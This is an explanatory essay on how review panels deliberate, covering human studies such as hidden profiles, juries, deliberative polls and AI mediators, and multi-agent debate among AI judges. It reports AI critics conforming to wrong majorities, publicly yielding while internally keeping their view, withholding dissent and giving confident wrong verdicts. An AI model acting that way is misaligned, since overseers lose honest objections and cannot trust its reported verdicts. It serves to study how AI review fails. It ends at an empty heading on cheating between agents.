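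Critics can also have different tools. Besides a critic with a drug database, the hospital could have one that runs a program to search the front page for names of illnesses. The hospital should probably require each critic to use its tool. When Spangher and colleagues let GPT-5 decide whether to search for further facts, 22.5% of its claims matched people's, a smaller share than when they gave it the facts.

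The most ambitious alternative is to train (fine-tune) a critic on a group's own judgments. Chen and colleagues suggest collecting the reasons that human raters give and using them to train better role-playing agents. In related work, *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each annotator would label a comment as toxic. A user could then choose the mix of annotators, or jury, whose predicted votes would decide the label. In a field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

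A hospital could ask patients to mark the sentences they misunderstood in several hundred leaflets, and train a critic to predict those marks. This would give the model evidence about patients that a persona lacks. The evidence would still come only from the patients who took part, so the critic might miss the difficulties of people who read little English if none of them were included. The hospital would also have to collect new marks when the leaflets changed, and keep some marked leaflets out of the training to test the critic's predictions.

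## What research on human panels shows about deliberation

The clinician, the patient and the privacy officer could report on the warfarin leaflet separately, or they could meet to discuss it. A meeting lets them combine what they know and correct each other's mistakes, but two of them could also talk the third out of a correct objection. Psychologists have studied both possibilities for decades, and the outcome seems to depend mostly on who knows what beforehand and how the group runs the discussion.

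### Facts that only one member knows

A group has most to gain from talking when its members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with a design psychologists now call a hidden profile. The facts that favour the best option are split among the members, so nobody can identify it from their own share.

One of their examples fits the leaflet. Suppose there are four reasons to send a draft as it stands and seven to hold it back, all equally important. Everyone on the panel knows all four reasons to send it but only one of the reasons to hold it. Each reviewer also knows two more reasons to hold it that no one else knows.

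| Reviewer | Reasons to send | Reasons to hold | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 4 | 3 | Send |
| Patient | 4 | 3 | Send |
| Privacy officer | 4 | 3 | Send |
| All three together | 4 | 7 | Hold |

A vote would be unanimous and wrong. Giving more weight to confident reviewers wouldn't help, because everyone's evidence favors the same wrong answer. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* explains this with a similar example about a criminal suspect. The panel will get this right only if its members tell each other what they know.

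They may well not do so, because any of the three can mention a fact they all know, but only one can mention a private fact. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already think. Suppose each reviewer mentions each reason to send the draft with probability 0.5, and each reason they know to hold it with probability 0.3. Each reason to send it then comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, the shared reason to hold it with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and each private reason with probability 0.3. On average the panel hears 3.5 reasons to send the draft and about 2.5 to hold it.

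Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the strongest candidate. When each member had read only part of it, 18% did, although the students knew that others might have different information. In one version, most members began by preferring the same weaker candidate, and discussion raised that candidate's support from 61% to 75%. In another, the members began divided between the two weaker candidates. The researchers had hoped that this disagreement would make groups search more widely, but it didn't help. All seven groups that did choose the strongest candidate happened to include at least two people who had preferred that candidate from the start.

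Later experiments mostly agree. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups mentioned far more shared facts than private ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that these groups were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

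*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises two measures that Lu and colleagues used to assess how well groups pool information. The share of a group's private facts that members mentioned had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of the group's decision, compared with only 0.25 for the share of the discussion spent on private facts. It therefore seems more important for a group to mention each fact once than to dwell on it.

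*Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper about meetings of children's heart specialists, cites a study in which clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses when important facts were split among the members.

Lack of motivation doesn't seem to be the main reason groups choose badly. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members had the same goals and earned money for a good decision, but groups still chose the worse option most of the time.

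Sharing every fact may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever chose the best candidate, because they tended to give more weight to facts that fitted their first preference. A clinician who has already decided that a leaflet is fine may likewise dismiss the patient's complaint about the missed-dose sentence as a matter of taste.

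### Majorities on juries

In real juries, the verdict usually follows the majority's first vote. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries. When a majority first voted to convict but some jurors disagreed, 86% of juries convicted, 5% acquitted and 9% couldn't agree. When the majority first voted to acquit, 91% acquitted. In 2001 Dennis Devine and colleagues reviewed later research and also concluded that the initial majority prevails about 90% of the time.

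Deliberation may still be useful. The first majority may usually be right, as Condorcet's theorem would predict if jurors are fairly reliable, and some juries talk for a while before they first vote. But a single juror who has noticed something important will probably not change the verdict. Sommers (2006) describes the usual explanation, that a larger majority fills more of the discussion with facts supporting its side, but adds that conformity also seems to play a part.

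A lone member with the right answer is much more likely to persuade the others when the answer is easy to demonstrate. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. The puzzle was solved by 9% of students working alone and 75% of small groups. Once someone explains why the 7 must be turned over, the others can see that it is right.

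The ibuprofen error is like this puzzle because the clinician can show the other two the NHS page. The patient has a harder time showing that the missed-dose sentence is difficult to understand when the other two find it clear. A majority is therefore most likely to override the patient on the kind of fault the patient is there to find.

### Racially mixed juries

Sommers tested whether a jury's racial make-up changes how it deliberates. The study used 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan, and most of the jurors were recruited while on jury duty. Fourteen juries were all white, and 15 had four white members and two Black members. Sommers chose two because a minority of one is especially likely to stay quiet. The jurors watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man for sexual assault, gave a verdict privately, and then deliberated for up to an hour.

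| Average for each jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deliberation | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Facts of the case discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Issues related to race raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The difference in length was statistically significant only after Sommers controlled for how evenly each jury was split at the start. In all five all-white juries that mentioned racism, members objected that it was irrelevant, compared with only two of the nine mixed juries that mentioned it.

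White jurors were responsible for most of the extra facts raised in mixed juries. Each white juror raised an average of 5.3 new facts in a mixed jury and 4.3 in an all-white one, while Black jurors raised 4.7. In private verdicts given before anyone spoke, 34% of white jurors in mixed juries voted guilty, compared with 51% in all-white juries. Sommers suggests that sitting in a mixed group reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice and to think more carefully.

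The study can't show that mixed juries reach better verdicts. Only one of the 29 juries convicted, 16 acquitted and 12 had not agreed after an hour, so there was too little variation to compare. It also used only one trial, in which race was an obvious issue. The case for stakeholder roles is usually about what the new member will say, but the study suggests that the new member's presence may also affect how the others prepare. A clinician who expects to discuss a leaflet with a patient may read it more carefully for clarity, even if the patient says very little.

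### Whether diversity can beat ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their simulation placed 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100 around a circle, and each solver searched for a high one using three step sizes. A solver at position 100 with steps of 1, 5 and 9 would check positions 101, 105 and 109, move whenever it found a higher number, and stop when none of its steps reached one. In a group, another solver then continued from that point.

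Groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged about 92.6, and groups of ten random solvers averaged about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random groups had more ways to get unstuck.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group of solvers beats an equally large group of the best ones. Roughly, the assumptions are that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that none always finds the best answer alone, and that whenever an answer falls short of the best, some type of solver can improve it. In an enormous pool of solvers drawn at random from these types, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type, so a group of them gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough random group will contain every type, so it never gets stuck.

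The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised this in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out a gap in the assumptions, which an extra condition can fix, but her main objection was that the theorem is trivial because it compares many copies of one solver with a group that can solve the problem by assumption. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness and had little to do with diversity. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation of the simulation. In another paper that year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem. When nearby numbers were similar, so that a method that worked in one place tended to work elsewhere, the best solvers usually did better than randomly chosen ones.

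Thompson's objection to the theorem seems right. The theorem still supports a reasonable warning against filling a panel with copies of its best member, but it doesn't justify replacing a good pharmacist with someone chosen at random. The model also assumes that everyone recognises an improvement when they see it. The clinician and the privacy officer disagree about whether removing the word "depression" from the front page would improve the leaflet, so the theorem can't be used to predict how well they would work together.

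### When other people's answers help

Experiments on estimating numbers seem to conflict on whether people should see each other's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, answered six questions about matters such as Swiss crime figures. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. They never spoke to each other, but for some questions they saw the average of the group's previous estimates, for others everyone's estimates, and for the rest only their own. Seeing other answers made the estimates much more alike and the students more confident, but it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the group's average.

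An identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite helps to explain this:

(error of the average)² = average squared individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose three reviewers estimate how many of last year's leaflets contained an error, and the true number is 100. They say 60, 90 and 180, which average 110. The squared error of the average is 10² = 100, the average squared individual error is 2,700, and diversity is 2,600.

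The reviewers then see the average, and each moves halfway towards it, to 85, 100 and 145. The average squared individual error falls to 750 and diversity to 650, but the average is still 110 and its squared error is still 100. The individual estimates are generally closer to the truth, but the panel's answer is no better, even though a manager who sees the narrower range may trust it more.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found evidence that discussion in small groups can make a crowd's average answer more accurate. They asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed half of the questions in groups of five, with a minute to agree on each answer, and then answered alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the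 average of 1,400 people's first answers. A second chance to think doesn't explain this, because people's answers to the questions they hadn't discussed hardly improved.

In both studies, estimates within a group became more alike. But Navajas and colleagues had many separate groups, and discussion made the groups' averages differ more from one another, so averaging across groups could cancel some of their mistakes. The agreed answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of those five or ten people's first estimates. They had a clear advantage only when three or more groups were averaged.

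The experiments also differed in what participants could learn from each other. Those in Zurich saw estimates without reasons, and some of the estimates were misleading. For the population density of Switzerland, a few huge guesses pulled the average of the first estimates up to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, people could ask why somebody had given a strange answer. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed more to their agreed answers than averaging or following the most confident person.

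Gürçay, Mellers and Baron designed the study in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) partly in reply to Lorenz and colleagues. Students saw the estimates of eight to ten people and had 90 seconds to exchange reasons in an online chat. Their second estimates were significantly better on 12 of 16 questions, while students who answered twice alone didn't improve on any. But these figures measure individual accuracy, which also improves in the example above even though the group's average doesn't change, so the result contradicts Lorenz and colleagues less than it seems to.

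*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence for the value of reasons. The researchers told half of 60 groups to share and combine their initial numbers. They told the other half to break the question into parts, for example by estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower as 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each. The groups that broke the question down made smaller errors. The difference was modest (p = 0.04), but in a further experiment the method reduced error more when people used it together than when they used it alone.

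These were all numerical questions with known answers, whereas a reviewer's main task is to notice faults. The difference between sharing verdicts and sharing reasons probably applies to review too. If the clinician says only "7 out of 10", the patient can do little except move closer to 7.

### Polarisation and deliberative polls

Discussion can also push a group towards an extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Each small group came from a single city. After discussion, the liberal groups had mostly become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. The views of members within each group had also become more alike, even in their anonymous answers.

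Psychologists call this group polarisation, and Stasser and Titus point out that it may have the same source as hidden profiles. If members mostly know different arguments for the side they already favour, each hears new reasons to favour it more strongly, even if nobody gives in to pressure. In a hidden profile, the private facts support the other side, but members tend not to mention them.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to avoid such problems. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants a briefing that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. Participants then talk in small mixed groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree. Afterwards they answer the survey again in private, and they are not asked to reach a common verdict.

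In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend event called America in One Room. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, compared with a control group that only took the surveys. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls. It found no regular or strong tendency for groups to polarise, to become uniform, or to move towards the views of their more privileged members.

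Fishkin and his collaborators have an interest in the method's success, but their results don't conflict with those from Colorado. Schkade and colleagues put like-minded people together, while a deliberative poll mixes people with different views and adds a briefing, moderators and experts. Comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters. In an experiment in Finland, Kim Strandberg and colleagues (2019) kept group composition the same by using only like-minded groups. Those that talked freely polarised, while those with a facilitator and rules for the discussion did not.

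For a hospital panel, the briefing could include the patient's record, the current prescribing information, and the best arguments for and against naming the patient's condition on the front page. A moderator could then ask the patient to speak before the clinician. Whoever writes the briefing strongly influences the result, so the team that built the leaflet system should not write it.

### AI mediators for human groups

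Human moderators are expensive, and some researchers have tried to replace them with AI. The best-known attempt is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their system, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works in these steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
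2. A language model drafts many possible statements of the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election chooses a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and group members' views were closer together afterwards. The revised statements also gave some extra weight to the minority's criticisms while keeping the majority's support. But 56% is a small margin, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system can match a professional mediator.

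The members also never talked to one another. The system chose statements that people were likely to endorse, without checking whether they were true. It might find wording about depression that both the patient and the privacy officer could accept, but a statement about ibuprofen that all three reviewers endorsed could still be dangerous.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested AI help on a task with a right answer. In an online chat, 138 groups of three people worked on a hidden-profile task about job candidates. A language model that didn't know which candidate was best could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or suggest an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. The share of groups that made the right choice was 32.6% without help and 56.5% with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group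 or to each member privately.

This is a large improvement, although more than two fifths of the groups with AI help still failed. Better pooling of facts may not explain all of it. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the groups without help may have had two correct members and one who disagreed. Groups brought out an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without help, 2.3 when the model wrote to everyone, and 1.9 when it wrote to members privately. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant, so the private messages raised accuracy as much as the public ones without clearly bringing out more private facts.

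### How to run the meeting

Reviewers should write down their objections before they meet, because written objections are less likely to get lost in the discussion, but they probably should not begin with a verdict. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which people solved a hidden profile 61% of the time when they didn't know what others preferred, and 28% when they did. Groups that exchanged facts before preferences succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began with preferences.

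The clinician, the patient and the privacy officer could therefore each list the faults they see and the evidence for them, without saying whether to send the leaflet. They would read each other's lists, ask questions, and only then give verdicts. People would still form private opinions, the problem that Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt identified, but those opinions would at least not determine how the discussion goes.

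The Delphi method, which Gürçay and colleagues describe, uses a similar sequence for estimates. Members give their answers and reasons separately, and a moderator circulates them without names. Members then revise their answers, and the process repeats. Anonymity prevents people from deferring to the most senior member, but it would work less well for the leaflet panel, where the other members need to know that it was the patient who found a sentence confusing.

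Nicholson and colleagues also list ways researchers have tried to solve hidden profiles. Changing the size of the group or making it answer to an outside audience didn't help. Telling members who knows about what improved both the exchange of information and the decision, and so did asking them to rank all the options. Groups with a norm of independent criticism also made better decisions than groups that valued consensus. The hospital could easily begin each meeting by saying that only the privacy officer knows who can see the leaflet, and that only the patient can tell whether it makes sense at home.

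Assigning people to argue a position has had mixed results. In one experiment, each member argued for a different candidate, which brought out more private facts but didn't improve the decision. In another, a devil's advocate procedure improved decisions but caused more personal friction. Sincere objections tend to work better than assigned ones, so a hospital might do more good by adding a second patient to the panel as an ally for the first. The second patient would confirm that the missed-dose sentence is confusing, and the clinician could no longer treat the complaint as one person's trouble. On ethics boards with only one nonscientist, that member has no such ally.

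Running several separate panels is worthwhile only for some questions. The hospital can't convene four panels for every leaflet, and it can't average four opinions about whether to mention depression. But it might ask four panels to estimate what share of patients would take the right dose after reading the standard paragraph on missed doses, keep the panels apart until each had agreed on a figure, and average the four figures. It could then give the paragraph to some patients and compare the estimates with the actual share.

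## What happens when AI critics discuss an output

Suppose three AI critics review the warfarin leaflet and only one notices the ibuprofen error. The leaflet passes by two to one if they vote straight away. If they talk first, the critic that noticed the error may convince the others, or they may persuade it to drop its correct objection. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", although the critics often aren't assigned sides, unlike the opponents in a debate before a judge.

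### What each critic sees

| Protocol | What a critic sees before giving its verdict | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | Only the output | A vote or an average |
| Taking turns | The output and everything said so far | A vote, or the critic that spoke first |
| Simultaneous rounds | At first only the output, then the others' replies from the round before | A vote after the last round |
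| Final judge | Only the output, in the simplest version | A judge that reads all the reports |

When critics take turns, the first speaker can influence everyone else. Having them all answer at the same time avoids this in the first round. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a version in which each agent answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and answers again, and the majority after the last round wins. A moderator can also run the exchange. In one protocol in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), the other agents talk for a set number of rounds, then send their reasoning to the moderator, which starts the next round. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that a majority vote is the most common way to settle the result, with a share of 46.4%. A judge that weighs the arguments decides in another 13.4%.

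### Judging with Many Minds

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether discussion makes AI judges more or less biased. They used 480 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, where human feedback marks one answer in each pair as better. A judge scored both answers from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won. A critic then criticised the judge's assessment and gave its own scores, after which the judge could revise its verdict. The discussion lasted three rounds, with roles taken from ChatEval, and the judge's last verdict counted.

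The researchers looked for four biases by changing the prompt and checking whether the verdict changed too:

- For position bias, they swapped the order of the two answers.
- For verbosity bias, they made the second answer longer without making it better.
- For bandwagon bias, they added a sentence saying that most people preferred one of the answers.
- For chain-of-thought bias, they asked the models to reason through the question before assessing the answers.

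Consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict with and without the change, so a judge that never changes its verdict scores 1. The table gives the results for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, when the answers in MT-Bench swapped places.

| Critic | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.772 | 0.621 | 0.642 |
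| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.772 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

Across nine pairings of judge and critic, one round of discussion lowered consistency by about 8 percentage points on average. The fall was about 11 points for chain-of-thought bias, 9 for position, 8 for verbosity and 4 for bandwagon. Further rounds changed little. Using a different model as critic didn't reliably help. Consistency fell least with Llama as the critic and most with DeepSeek-V3.

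Ma and colleagues also tested a final judge. Two to four models gave verdicts independently, and the final judge read them in shuffled order. In one version it selected the best verdict, and in the other it wrote a new one. Consistency was only about 1.4 points lower than with a single judge, mainly because of the pools of two models, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. With four verdicts, a final judge that wrote its own was significantly more consistent than a single judge when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4o-mini on CALM-Alignment, consistency rose from 0.793 to 0.854.

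For the hospital, this favours collecting independent reports on the leaflet and giving them to one judge. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because the final judge read more verdicts than the judge in the discussions did, and nobody was trying to persuade it.

### Bias or noise?

In the discussions, the researchers prompted the critic to find weaknesses in the judge's reasoning and encouraged it to reach a different verdict. A critic that must object will sometimes lead a judge to abandon a good verdict and sometimes a bad one. The pairs of answers for which this happens may change with the prompt, even if neither model is biased by the order of the answers.

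Consistency can't distinguish this noise from bias. Suppose a judge reverses its preference on 30 of 100 pairs when the answers swap places. It has a strong position bias if it chose the answer shown first in both orders on all 30 pairs, but none if it did so on 15 and chose the answer shown second on the other 15. Its consistency is 0.70 either way. Consistency also differs from accuracy, since a judge that called every pair a tie would have a consistency of 1.

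It would take surprisingly little noise to produce the results in the table. Leave ties aside, and suppose that discussion reverses each verdict at random with probability f, separately for the original and the swapped pair. The two verdicts then change relative to each other with probability g = 2f(1 − f), and consistency falls from c to

c(1 − g) + (1 − c)g = c − g(2c − 1).

For c to fall from 0.772 to 0.696, g must be 0.14, which makes f about 0.076. Randomly reversing one verdict in thirteen would therefore account for the whole fall with the same-model critic. With GPT-4o-mini as critic, the reversal rate would have to be about one in six.

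Ma and colleagues also tested a critic called PINE, a Qwen model modified so that the order of the answers cannot affect it. With PINE as critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 0.793 alone to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. With a copy of GPT-4o-mini as critic, consistency fell to 0.667 after one round. So criticism by itself doesn't have to make a judge less consistent. But PINE's design removes both random reactions to the order and any order bias, so this result can't separate the two either.

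A better control would repeat the discussion after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording one sentence of the instructions. If consistency fell as much as it does when the order of the answers is swapped, the extra inconsistency would be noise. The researchers could also have counted how many of the reversals favoured the first answer. A noisy judge is still a problem for a hospital, but the hospital can average out noise by repeating reviews, which wouldn't remove a bias.

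### How many answers change without any discussion

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of control that the bias study needed. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

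| Condition | Answers that changed | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than a third of the answers changed even though nobody had argued against them. The wording of the request also mattered. On a harder set of science questions, 8.8% of answers changed when the model was neutrally asked for its answer again, and 16.7% changed when it was asked to reconsider. Having to respond to a critic is a much stronger prompt to reconsider than either request, so some of a judge's changes probably have little to do with the critic's arguments.

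Even when the model had kept its answer after reconsidering it, seeing the answer of another copy of itself still led it to switch to that answer 29.3% of the time. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Growing agreement among critics is therefore very weak evidence that their verdict is improving.

### Conformity and confident mistakes

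In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic studies of conformity, participants heard everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer to an easy question, and they gave that answer too on about 32% of such trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this figure as the baseline for a version in which a language model sees seven others give the same wrong answer.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how many of the others are right. Hao and colleagues showed a model four answers and varied how many were correct. Its accuracy was 5.6% when none was correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. On these figures, a lone critic that has spotted the ibuprofen error would seldom persuade another critic that also hears from three who missed it.

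*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) also found that models conform more as the majority grows. A single dissenter didn't reduce conformity among the models and may have increased it, whereas people conform much less when even one other person breaks with the majority.

A critic that gives in to the others may not have changed its assessment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a unanimous majority and found that they still represented their original premise. If this happens in review, a hospital that reads only the critics' final verdicts would lose useful objections, so it should keep the first reports too.

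Instructions can also make critics seem to disagree more than they do. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss political and social questions. The models strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to be friendly, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to be hostile. Yet in every type of group, more than 90% of the final choices matched the initial ones. These were matters of opinion, so the models had less reason to change their answers than they would on a factual question, such as the right dose of warfarin.

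A critic's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 act as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Only about 58% of the verdicts given with at least 90% confidence were correct, a slightly lower share than for verdicts given with 60% to 70% confidence. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that an eloquent but incorrect argument can beat a sound one.

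Something like this may explain the results of Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, who gave small models the correct answer and had them mark other answers right or wrong. After discussion, no group they tested did better than its strongest member had done alone. The most accurate group of copies of one model fell 0.77 percentage points short, and the most accurate group of different models fell 3.29 points short. The researchers suggest that a bare verdict gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that was right. Voting without discussion hardly helped, with the best panel of three scoring 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

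### Discussion against a vote at the same cost

Three critics that talk for three rounds produce nine replies, so a fair comparison is with nine independent verdicts. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with a pool of 23 small models. Discussion beat a single answer, but it did not beat a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Hao and colleagues similarly found that sharing full reasoning used 57% more tokens than private reconsideration and gave the same majority accuracy. Sharing changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

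*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical reason for this. Suppose that a critic's belief about the leaflet works like an urn of ten balls, seven marked "unsafe" (the correct verdict) and three marked "safe". It draws a ball to decide what to say. After each round, it adds one ball for every verdict it has heard. If the other critics have similar urns, about 70% of the verdicts it hears will be "unsafe". After hearing n verdicts, the expected share of "unsafe" balls is

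(7 + 0.7n) ÷ (10 + n) = 0.7.

A discussion may raise or lower the share of critics who are right, but on average the share stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The critics' views become more alike, but their expected accuracy doesn't change.

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025), by Hu, Tan and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion from different assumptions, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains in comparing the two theories. In Hu and colleagues' theory, the critics exchange reasons, which can point to the right way of understanding the problem. If at least one critic starts with the right understanding, its argument makes the others more likely to adopt it, and discussion then does better than the first majority vote. But the proof also assumes that the critics'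 replies are independent once the understanding is fixed, which is unlikely to be true of copies of one model.

The urn model describes critics that exchange little more than verdicts, while Hu and colleagues' theory describes critics that can recognise a good argument. Which fits the hospital's panel better depends on the fault. A critic that says only "unsafe" adds another verdict, as in the urn model, but one that says "the NHS page on warfarin rules out ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed" gives the others a claim they can check.

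### When discussion helped

Hu and colleagues tested their method on AI judges that gave their verdicts simultaneously in each round, until they all agreed or ran out of rounds. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which response follows an instruction, discussion beat a majority vote for all four models. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved most, from 77.8% to 81.8%. But on a set of reasoning problems, discussion lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 81.8% to 74.0%. The results also don't show how well the same number of independent verdicts would have done.

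In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, groups of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups of copies of one model. Even so, voting over independent answers was at least as efficient for the same budget.

The best explanation of when a correct minority can win comes from Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. Suppose that a few critics on a large panel have noticed the ibuprofen error and the rest haven't. In each round, a critic in this minority hides its view with probability c, and if it does, it comes to hold the majority's view with probability a. If it speaks, the disagreement makes critics reconsider, and the minority gains an average of γ members for each one who spoke, after subtracting any it loses. In each round, the size of the minority is therefore multiplied by

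1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if this exceeds 1, which happens when c is below γ ÷ (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 16% a round if 40% of its members keep quiet, but shrinks by 17% a round and eventually disappears if 70% do.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for both a private and a public answer. They used hidden profiles, in which each agent holds clues that the others lack. Teams whose members withheld dissent more often gained less from discussion, as the formula predicts, both on the researchers' own task and on two of three other tests. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers forced agents to follow the majority in public, the gain from discussion almost vanished.

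Models that reason before answering withheld less information, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only evidence that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that does not reason before answering, revealed more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion.

Discussion helped most on HiddenBench, a test in which each private clue rules out one option. It helped much less on a test of medical diagnosis, where most private clues were neutral and even the crucial one was weak evidence compared with the facts everyone knew. So in the more successful cases, one participant had a correct argument or a fact that the others lacked, and the others could see why it mattered.

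A panel is less useful when its critics are copies of the same model reading the same text. In Ji's study, the second round of discussion seldom added anything new. The panel did clearly better than a single smaller model on two of six collections of claims, worse on one and about the same on three. Its largest lead was 8.5 points, but on that same collection it scored 1.3 points below a reasoning model. The first speaker also tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. On scientific claims, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order of speakers.

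A strong final judge can improve on a weak discussion. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) reports that such a judge helped groups of weaker models more than groups of stronger ones. Some of the benefit presumably came from the judge's own ability, so the hospital should first check how well that judge does without the discussion.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

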